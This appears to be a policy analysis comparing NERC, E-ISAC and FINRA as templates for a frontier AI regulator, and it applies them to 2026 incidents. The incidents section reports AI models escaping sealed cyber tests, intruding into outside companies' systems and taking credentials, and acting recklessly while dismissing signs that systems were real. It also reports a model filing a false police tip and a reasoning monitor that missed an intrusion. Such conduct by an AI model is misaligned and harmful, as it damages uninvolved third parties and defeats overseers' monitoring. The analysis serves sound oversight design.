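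According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors a government agency like the FAA that could block a model's release from the day the agency opened. Such an agency would avoid most of the legal problems with giving a private body regulatory power. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency industry funding, flexible hiring and faster procedures, but argues that it has never given a direct regulator all three. That is true, but some regulators have some of them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, is funded by fees from the national banks it supervises and sets its own pay scale, though its pay is nowhere near the $1 million a year that Thomas expects a good AI engineer to cost.

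Trump's own view of regulation persuaded some people to look for alternatives. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues against a regulator that the White House controls. He wants independent organizations to set standards and audit companies' existing safety systems. This would keep the president further from individual decisions, but without a supervisor, nobody could force a company to comply if it ignored its auditor.

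### Who should write the standards?

Other critics want more government involvement. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), published by the progressive Roosevelt Institute, draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that SROs can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. A coalition letter that September also insisted that the government set the standards.

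FINRA's record gives these critics some support. Kahn reports that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to give high-risk firms that label. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it worked from public records of complaints and penalties. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply fully.

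Supporters can reply that in a supervised SRO the government makes the final decision on every standard. That is true, but whoever writes the first draft usually decides which problems come first, and a supervisor can approve only what it receives. NERC's critics make the same complaint about power companies. Thomas also argues that watching perhaps a dozen AI developers should be easier than watching more than 3,000 brokerages, but having fewer firms also makes each one matter more to the regulator.

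The first draft of a proposal can settle which harms a regulator covers. Google's paper limits the FARO to frontier models, mainly their cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and leaves chatbots, jobs and privacy to other laws. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as how to solve it. A narrow remit is practical for an incident body, which could hardly investigate every bad answer from a chatbot, but it could exclude some serious incidents. For instance, a model might deceive its developer during a test without involving a weapon or any computer network outside the laboratory.

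In the same paper, Google includes the American Medical Association among its precedents, which it describes as private bodies that enforce binding rules on their members under government supervision. But doctors do not have to join the association, and state boards license them. NERC and FINRA fit Google's description much better.

### The choices that a FINRA label leaves open

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body under the SEC could be reasonable. They are more concerned with how to copy FINRA than whether to, and warn that a badly designed body might need rebuilding after its "first crisis of confidence". Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI advisor at NIST.

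Nguyen and colleagues are concerned first about funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many ratings proved far too generous. Their proposal would therefore split the work into three parts. Funders outside the industry would pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software. Public-interest institutions would run the tests, for example by pairing national security researchers at RAND with civil rights specialists at the Center for Democracy & Technology.

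The separation makes sense, but it needs a stable source of outside money. Congress is the obvious source, but Thomas chose industry funding because he considers appropriations unstable. A philanthropic foundation might pay for a while, but few would promise to support a national regulator indefinitely. The network of institutions would also need one organization in charge during an emergency, or the developer could spend the first hours of an incident explaining itself to several evaluators.

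Evaluators now generally get access to a model only if its developer allows it, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering both access and several years of funding, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Access would extend to models that companies use only internally. It would also help investigators after an incident, who could do little with a written account of a model they were not allowed to run.

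They also point out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would produce such information, which would make it a target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making ratings public, sharing findings confidentially with the laboratory, and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities. An incident unit would need similar levels of access, because a full report on how an attacker got around a model's safeguards could show other attackers how to do it. But too much secrecy would keep the warning from engineers without clearances who could fix the same flaw elsewhere.

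Their final technical point is that a single test result soon goes out of date, because models change and developers learn to do well on familiar tests. They would rather certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring than a model's score on one day. That makes their design more useful after release than a one-off 30-day review. It also creates more work for evaluators, who must keep watching dozens of models, and the three experts themselves say nobody has yet done frontier evaluation at scale.

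Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but that Hassabis's plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had proved effective, but he did not set a date or explain who would decide whether they had. NERC's standards stayed voluntary until the 2003 blackout pushed Congress to act.

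### The order stalls

By August the administration had a framework for evaluating models. Officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but declined to publish it. Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There may be good security reasons to hide the details of a test for bioweapons knowledge, but they do not obviously apply to the basic rules on who tests what and what happens to a model that fails.

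Officials were also circulating a draft executive order that would create an SRO for developers of the most advanced models. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information, which reported in late August that work on the order had stalled (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*, noted that the White House was at the same time considering a ban on Chinese open models, over the objections of Nvidia and other technology companies. The White House has shown no public sign since then of reviving the draft.

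By signing the order, the president could have sponsored a voluntary body and directed agencies to work with it, but only Congress could require every frontier developer to join and give the body's rules the force of law.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House chose a looser arrangement, a voluntary accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. xAI had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft, which take part in the Forum's information-sharing agreement, are not among the signatories.

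According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. According to the accord, it may later make sense to write the steps into law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes a voluntary agreement built on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

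The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Moral obligations have a poor record in this industry. Anthropic, for example, abandoned its safety guarantee. The FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, so the accord may have some legal effect, but lawyers could dispute at length whether a company's controls were "robust".

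The audits resemble the first stage of Google's FARO, except that Google would have sent the confidential reports to an outside regulator. Under the accord, they go to a committee of the company's own directors, who owe their duties to the company and may have approved the decisions that the auditor criticizes. Directors can still make good use of a frank report, particularly if managers have been hiding a problem from them, but they have much less reason to warn a competitor about the problem.

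An auditor's independence is also of little use without an agreed standard to audit against. Auditors of American companies apply common rules, and another supervised private body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects their work. Congress created the board after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. Two weeks before the accord, Gadinis had argued for independent standards as well as audits, but the companies promised only the audits.

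Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Scribner and colleagues reported that he expected to choose an AI czar within three or four days, after consulting the Republican leaders of the House and Senate. The committee could become a modest version of the SRO's board if it received the audit reports and had staff to check them, but it is unclear from Trump's description whether its members could ask for either.

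Some experts thought the balance was about right. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by NPR, that the accord left companies room to improve safety as well as capabilities. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to the summer's hacking incidents. Amodei signed the accord but said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

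An attempt to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board failed in Congress the same day. A Senate draft and a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed other ways to set federal rules. Several states had already passed their own laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June blueprint, names those in California, New York and Illinois as a basis for a national framework and argues that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the September accord does not appear to include an equivalent requirement.

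The week before the accord, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. NPR's report gives no details, and Trump played down the idea of cooperating much further. When the two governments made this agreement, American developers had no general federal duty to report AI incidents to anyone.

The companies still could not treat government review as optional. In October, Lawfare described the combination of voluntary reviews, export controls and official requests as a licensing system in practice, even though the June order had disclaimed one. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). A developer preparing a release that month therefore had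 to satisfy officials whose tests the public could not read, and then report on its safety to its own board.

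## The test intrusions of summer 2026 traced through both models

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had also entered outside companies' systems during security tests. AI had no supervised SRO, so the companies largely decided for themselves when to tell the victims, one another and the public. The dates they have given make it possible to estimate what a body like the E-ISAC or FINRA would have changed.

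### What happened and when

Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same outside tester, Irregular. In its exercises, a model had to find information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The test machines should have had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and the models entered real companies' systems. OpenAI's model, by contrast, got onto the internet on its own, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

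Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most exact dates. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its test records on 23 July, and it stopped all its security tests the same day. By the next day it had found three intrusions among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. In the most serious one, the model took login details and reached several hundred rows of live data. Another affected 15 outside systems. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and tried to contact the three victims, but had reached only two when it published its report on 30 July. Neither had noticed the intrusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a spokesperson declined to name the victims.

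The search had missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent AI evaluator that was going to investigate. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

When Anthropic disclosed the fourth intrusion on 9 September, it also changed its explanation of the others. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behavior. It now thought the models had been too ready to dismiss signs that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to complete their task. A regulator that insisted on knowing the cause before accepting a report might have waited six more weeks.

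Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls the company's account "very brief and vague". On 7 August, a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta for a time-stamped timeline and the date it told the victim, and asked whether it had notified any federal agency. A compulsory report would normally contain all of this, but the senator could only request it.

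Google took longer to go public, confirming three May intrusions on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular said it had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, about seven weeks before Google's confirmation. Google said it had contacted the affected companies but did not say when. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), the model took no information and stopped once it identified the companies as real.

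The false police tip was a different kind of incident. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, pretending it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The delay was 81 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes it as two months.

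| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Corrective steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Tests stopped 23 July, new safeguards announced 31 August |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Wider search of records |
| Meta | Unclear | By 5 August | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear |
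| Google | May | Probably late July | By 18 September | 18 September | Irregular changed its testing process |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | Internal tests cut off from the live internet |

### The channels that already existed

All four developers had signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories that the agreement covers: weaknesses in frontier models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to access or manipulate the models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and acting autonomously.

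The intrusions fit the third category reasonably well, but a tester's faulty network settings do not clearly fit any category, and sharing is voluntary in any case. Anthropic's July report states that OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its search. It does not mention a warning through the Forum, though one may have been sent privately.

The developers' legal duties to report were also narrow. California's law mostly defines a critical safety incident by death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported any injuries from these tests. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but exempts most testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could dispute whether it applies to a test that was meant to be sealed but reached the internet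 by accident.

A government-backed centre might have filled the gap. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) and assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he did not want to duplicate what companies already had. The centre appears to have played no part in the summer's events.

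In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee on 4 June that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export law. Seven weeks later, Anthropic learned of a competitor's incident from a public announcement, which weakens his case for existing channels. But a new centre would face the same legal doubts unless Congress or the agencies resolved them.

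### The same summer under two bodies

The two hypothetical versions below begin with Anthropic's search on 23 July, as in reality. They rest on these assumptions:

- In both versions, every American frontier developer belongs to the body, but Irregular does not.
- In the E-ISAC version, Anthropic phones the centre on the day it stops its tests. The centre warns all developers the next day, and they take a week to search their records.
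- In the FINRA version, a rule requires developers to seal off their tests. They have 30 days to report a serious violation, as brokers do under Rule 4530, and they use all 30. The regulator sends out a warning on the day it receives a report and opens an examination within a week. Charges take at least six months more.
- Google concludes by 31 July that its models entered real systems.

| Date | What happened | E-ISAC version | FINRA version |
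|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic finds signs of internet access and stops its tests | Anthropic tells the centre (assumed) | The regulator knows nothing |
| 24 July | Anthropic confirms three intrusions | All developers get a warning and can check their tests (assumed) | Anthropic's 30 days begin |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and reaches two victims | Same | Same |
| By 31 July | Irregular has told the other laboratories | Meta and Google finish searching their records (assumed) | Google's 30 days begin (assumed) |
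| 23 August | – | – | Anthropic's report is due, and the regulator warns other developers (assumed) |
| 30 August | – | – | Google's report is due, and Anthropic's examination has begun (assumed) |
| 18 September | Google confirms its intrusions | Google need not say anything publicly | The regulator has known about Google's case for 19 days (assumed) |
| March 2027 or later | – | No penalty | Possible charges against Anthropic (assumed) |

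### A confidential warning

In the E-ISAC version, Meta and Google could have started checking on 24 July, three to seven days before Irregular actually told them. The gain is modest because Irregular was already acting as an informal warning centre for its clients.

The centre would also have reached developers that did not use Irregular. That could have been worth more than a few days, because the problem extended beyond one tester. When Anthropic checked its own internal tests, it found other configuration errors that its models had used, although none led to a break-in to outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these errors and the repairs.

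But confidentiality could have made the warning less useful. The most valuable detail was Irregular's name, since a developer that knew it could go straight to the right tests. Under a code like NERC's, a report that names another company gets the strictest protection, so the centre would have needed Anthropic's permission to share the name. A cautious first bulletin might only have told developers to check whether any of their sealed tests could reach the internet.

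The centre's staff would know that Anthropic had made the report, and the information firewall would keep the report from any enforcement staff. Anthropic would still have to tell the victims. The centre could perhaps help find the third victim through its government contacts, but it would have no duty to. It also could not order anyone to stop testing. Anthropic stopped voluntarily, but another developer could read the warning and carry on.

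The public would probably have learned less under a confidential system. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then urged other laboratories to do the same. Blunt Rochester could question Meta because Meta had made a public statement. If all the companies had reported privately, their engineers might have fixed the problem just as quickly, but lawmakers might not have learned that several companies had made the same mistake.

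### A compulsory report

FINRA's 30-day deadline would have been too slow to help in Anthropic's case. Anthropic published its findings six days after confirming the intrusions, while the rule would have given it until 23 August. Under an assumed three-day deadline, the regulator would have received the report and warned other developers on 27 July, about when Irregular actually warned them. For Google, even the 30-day deadline would have made a difference, because a regulator would have known about its intrusions almost three weeks before the public did.

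FINRA's record of which suppliers brokers use is a better template than its deadline. An AI regulator with a similar list would have known at once which developers used Irregular. It could have told them to check their tests with Irregular first, without revealing which developer had made the report.

The examiners could also have demanded the records that the senator requested from Meta, which they would have needed to decide who was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Each side could therefore blame the other, and an examiner who saw only one side's records might easily reach the wrong conclusion.

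The threat of a penalty could make developers more careful or less willing to look for violations. Under wording like Rule 4530's, the 30-day reporting period could start before a developer had found its own violation. Anthropic had held the records of the January intrusion for months before it discovered the intrusion. By its own account, it generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests were over. An examiner could argue that Anthropic should have looked sooner, and that argument would give every developer a reason to monitor its tests. But a lawyer might advise against searching 481 million old records if each discovery could lead to a charge. A regulator could reduce that risk by promising lighter treatment to companies that search voluntarily and report what they find.

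In this version, the regulator could order a halt to testing, though the order would be more likely to hold up in court if the supervisor signed it. An order would have added nothing in Anthropic's case, because the company had already stopped, but it might have mattered for a developer that wanted to keep testing while it investigated. The regulator could not give orders to Irregular, which would not be a member. It could, however, forbid its members to use Irregular until the fault was fixed, which would have protected every client at once.

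The regulator could also have turned one company's fixes into a rule for all companies. By the end of August, Anthropic had asked outside testers working with its less restricted models to keep tests off the internet by default, check this before each evaluation, tell the model exactly which systems it could enter, and monitor the test as it ran. Anthropic cannot impose these measures on Google's or Meta's partners. A binding rule could cover them, although it would probably take months to adopt.

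Under FINRA's rule, firms report to the regulator, not to victims, so Anthropic would have had to contact the victims separately under this model, too. An AI rule could set a separate deadline for telling victims. This would matter most when a model has taken login details, because the victim won't know to change them until it learns they were taken.

### Months lost before anyone looked

Faster reporting could have shortened the delay at Anthropic by only a few days, because most of it came before the company discovered the intrusions. The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three went unnoticed for about three.

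If Anthropic had instead noticed the January intrusion within a week and phoned an E-ISAC-style centre the same day, other developers could have checked their tests by early February. That would have been at least two months before Anthropic's next known intrusion and three months before Google's. Irregular says that the same security problems caused the incidents at the different laboratories, so fixing these problems early might have prevented most of the incidents.

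An AI body would therefore need a way to make developers look for intrusions during their tests. A FINRA-style body could examine whether they monitor their tests. An E-ISAC-style centre could offer to search their records automatically, much as CRISP does with utilities' network traffic.

The monitoring method would matter in both versions. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior. But another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the intrusion that worried the company most, because it accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. A body that set monitoring standards would have to require network evidence as well as the model's own explanation.

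The police tip would have been even harder to catch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions had banned destructive submissions but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model did not break into any system, so a search for intrusions could easily miss the tip, and a FINRA-style duty to report serious violations probably would not cover it. An E-ISAC-style centre would welcome it as a near miss, but only if Anthropic had noticed it and chosen to report it.

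Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the tip and similar cases had minimal impact, and that it briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies. The police, however, objected to the delay in notifying them, and neither the E-ISAC nor FINRA exists to notify police departments.

### Tasks outside both models

Most victims of an AI incident may have no connection with the developer. The E-ISAC mainly serves companies that run or depend on the grid, and FINRA protects investors who chose a broker. The companies the AI models broke into had not chosen to be involved, and two did not know they had been attacked until Anthropic contacted them. Somebody would have to find such victims, help them secure their systems and tell them whether they now owe notices to their own customers. CISA or the FBI could do some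 of this, but only if the incident unit had a duty to call them.

Testers would also be outside the membership unless the law required them to join. Even then, some testers are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. On 4 August, the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An American self-regulator could ask Anthropic about the model's behavior, but it could not examine or fine the institute.

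Openly released models are harder still, because a university or a small company could download one, run a similar exercise with the same mistake, and have no duty to tell anyone. The developer might never find out. If it did, it could publish a warning and fix its next version, but it could not stop tests on other people's computers or recall the copies. An incident unit could accept reports from anyone, as the E-ISAC does from companies that NERC does not regulate. It would then need staff to sort useful reports from mistaken ones, and money to serve people who pay no assessments.

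Foreign developers might receive public warnings, but they would have little reason to send confidential reports to an American body. The regulator could require reports as a condition of selling in the United States, though that requirement would not cover a laboratory that sells nothing there. If such a laboratory's model broke into an American hospital during a test, the incident unit could help the hospital and warn others, but it would need help from the laboratory's own government to stop the test.

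## What the cases share, where they differ, and how capture could arise with few members

NERC, FINRA and the horse-racing authority all collect money from the industries they regulate, and each answers to a federal agency. They differ in how far their agencies can overrule them, who sits on their boards, and what happens to a report after a company submits it. The last row of the table shows Thomas's July design, the most detailed of the AI proposals.

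| Body | Supervisor's power over rules | Board | Funding | Compulsory reports | Separation from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NERC** | FERC can order, approve or remand a standard, but not write it | Independent trustees and the chief executive | Assessments on utilities | Serious cyber incidents | Regional bodies do most enforcement |
| **E-ISAC** | Writes no rules, but FERC approves its budget as part of NERC's | NERC's trustees, advised by industry executives | Mostly NERC's assessments | Receives NERC's compulsory cyber reports | Information firewall |
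| **FINRA** | SEC can approve, reject or rewrite | Public governors, who narrowly outnumber the ten from industry, and the chief executive | Mostly fees from firms | Serious violations, complaints and other events | No published firewall |
| **Horse-racing authority** | FTC can approve, reject or rewrite | Five of nine directors from outside the industry | Industry | Veterinarians' treatment records, among others | No known firewall |
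| **Thomas's AI design** | Supervisor can order, approve, reject or rewrite | Independent majority of two or three | Levy on computing providers | Not specified | Enforcement staff separate from test designers, but no firewall for reports |

An AI body would have far fewer members than NERC or FINRA. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms, and NERC's register lists well over a thousand companies. About six American companies train frontier models. METR, the independent evaluator, names five that have piloted risk assessments with it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. xAI would be the sixth, and Microsoft is arguably a seventh.

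With so few members, supervision would be easier in some ways because an agency could get to know each company well. But each company's vote, fee and cooperation would matter much more. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organize more easily than large ones because each member gains enough to make the effort worthwhile.

### Three companies out of six

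Suppose an AI body copied NERC's two-thirds threshold and gave each developer one vote. With six developers, a rule would need four votes to pass, so three opponents could block it. If one developer abstained or merged with another, only five votes would count. The rule would still need four, since three of five is only 60%, so two opponents could block it.

For *n* voters, the smallest group that can block a rule is a third of *n*, rounded down, plus one:

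| Voters | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3,200 | 2,134 | 1,067 |

Two or three AI companies could agree on a position in one informal meeting. Brokerage firms don't vote on FINRA's ordinary rules, but if they did, opponents of a rule would have to win over more than a thousand firms to block it.

NERC's other voting rules would also work badly with only six voters. Its 75% quorum would require five of the six developers to respond, so any two could block a ballot by not responding. The lower 60% threshold that NERC can use for standards ordered by FERC would make no difference, since 60% of six still rounds up to four.

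Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and the three developers could block a rule together. NERC limits each corporate group to one vote per segment, but a minority stake would not make these companies a single group. They compete hard, and an investor can't dictate Anthropic's vote, so they might well disagree. A statute could at least require members to disclose such stakes before a ballot.

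Another possible trio is Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the body as modelled on FINRA, but it would have no equivalent of the SEC to supervise it.

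Giving other groups votes could weaken a developers' veto. Under NERC's formula, a segment with six voters has a weight of 0.6. If business customers, security researchers and cloud companies each had a segment with at least ten voters, the total weight would be 3.6. A rule that all three supported would then pass with 83%, even if every developer opposed it. But Amazon and Google are both developers and cloud companies, and many business customers depend on the developers.

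FINRA avoids the problem of member ballots by leaving ordinary rules to its board. After dealers used their control of NASD committees to shield themselves from the NASD's staff, the SEC's 1996 order required outsiders to hold at least half the seats on the NASD's board.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to reverse its public-majority rules and let industry governors outnumber public governors by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. The largest would have ten, nine and the chief executive. Industry could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations, finance and regulatory policy, but not on the audit committee.

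FINRA argues that circumstances have changed since the 1990s. It no longer owns Nasdaq, its professional staff control enforcement decisions, and the SEC still supervises it. It also expects the change to bring in more expertise and a wider range of firms. These points are reasonable, and no longer owning Nasdaq does remove a large conflict of interest. But the dealers of the 1990s also used their committee seats to influence discipline and admissions, and firms would have reason to do that whether or not their regulator owned a market. If Congress wants a public majority on an AI body, it should require one in the statute, so that neither the board nor the supervisor could remove it.

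It would also have to decide who chooses the public governors. Thomas would require each candidate to win a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones, so that the companies respect the people who oversee them. But if the board had four industry governors, any two could block a candidate they expected to be strict. A better rule might let the industry governors object publicly without giving them a veto.

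### What each developer would pay

This example assumes that an AI body spends $200 million a year. Half of that would pay for 100 engineers if a good engineer costs $1 million, as Thomas estimates, leaving the rest for computing, security and other staff. The table compares direct fees with Thomas's levy on computing providers. It assumes that the six developers account for 60% of the computing power covered by the levy and that providers pass on the whole cost.

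| Payer | Assumed share of direct fees | Direct fee | Cost under the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 35% | $70 million | $42 million |
| Developer B | 25% | $50 million | $30 million |
| Developer C | 20% | $40 million | $24 million |
| Developer D | 10% | $20 million | $12 million |
| Developer E | 5% | $10 million | $6 million |
| Developer F | 5% | $10 million | $6 million |
| All other users | 0% | $0 | $80 million |

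If Developer A stopped paying direct fees while it fought the body in court, the body would lose more than a third of its income. An average FINRA member lacks this leverage because it pays only about 0.03% of FINRA's regulatory fees, or roughly $310,000, though the largest brokers pay far more. Under the levy, A would bear 21% of the cost but would not pay the body directly unless it also supplied computing power.

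That exception matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. If they supplied 65% of the computing power, they would pay $130 million of the $200 million. The levy therefore spreads the cost more widely than the leverage. Congress would also have to decide whether companies that run their own data centres, such as Meta and xAI, count as computing providers. If they did not, they could avoid much of the levy.

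Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor would approve the budget, and the statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing. The lower limit would help keep the companies from underfunding the body, but its income could still drop because spending on computing could fall sharply in a downturn.

NERC's assessments are compulsory and a supervisor approves its budget, but the organizations that pay the assessments still press it to spend less. NERC plans to raise assessments by 10.3% a year from 2027 to 2029. In July 2026 comments, the American Public Power Association and two allied groups asked it to keep the increases slightly below 10% a year, partly by rebuilding its reserves more slowly. The request was modest, since increases of 9.9% a year would put 2029 assessments less than $2 million below the planned $153 million.

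The groups also asked NERC to defer, phase or streamline lower-priority work. This is a fair request from utilities whose customers pay the bill. NERC can refuse such requests, as it did in 2024 when the same groups urged it to add affordability to its long-term strategy. An AI body might find it harder to refuse a company that paid a third of its budget, especially if that company considered the incident unit a lower priority.

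### Evidence that only the company can release

An AI body would depend on the developers for most of its facts, as METR's recent work with Anthropic illustrates.

Anthropic gave METR internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information before publication, and let METR disclose the removals. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had good reason to want to see it.

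METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside evaluator with good access can therefore disagree publicly with a company, even when the company controls what evidence the evaluator may publish.

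Anthropic replied in a letter to a House of Commons committee that had asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, and that Anthropic could not give it to the committee. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day, 4 December. He recognized the case against publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

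Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on an earlier assessment of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond the cases noted in the report. The November assessment, by contrast, covered how Anthropic does its research, which is among the things a competitor would most like to know. Incident reports would probably vary in the same way. A company could describe a faulty firewall without revealing much, but explaining how a new training method made a model reckless could reveal a valuable secret.

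People inside a company who speak to an evaluator may also feel at risk. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

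Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

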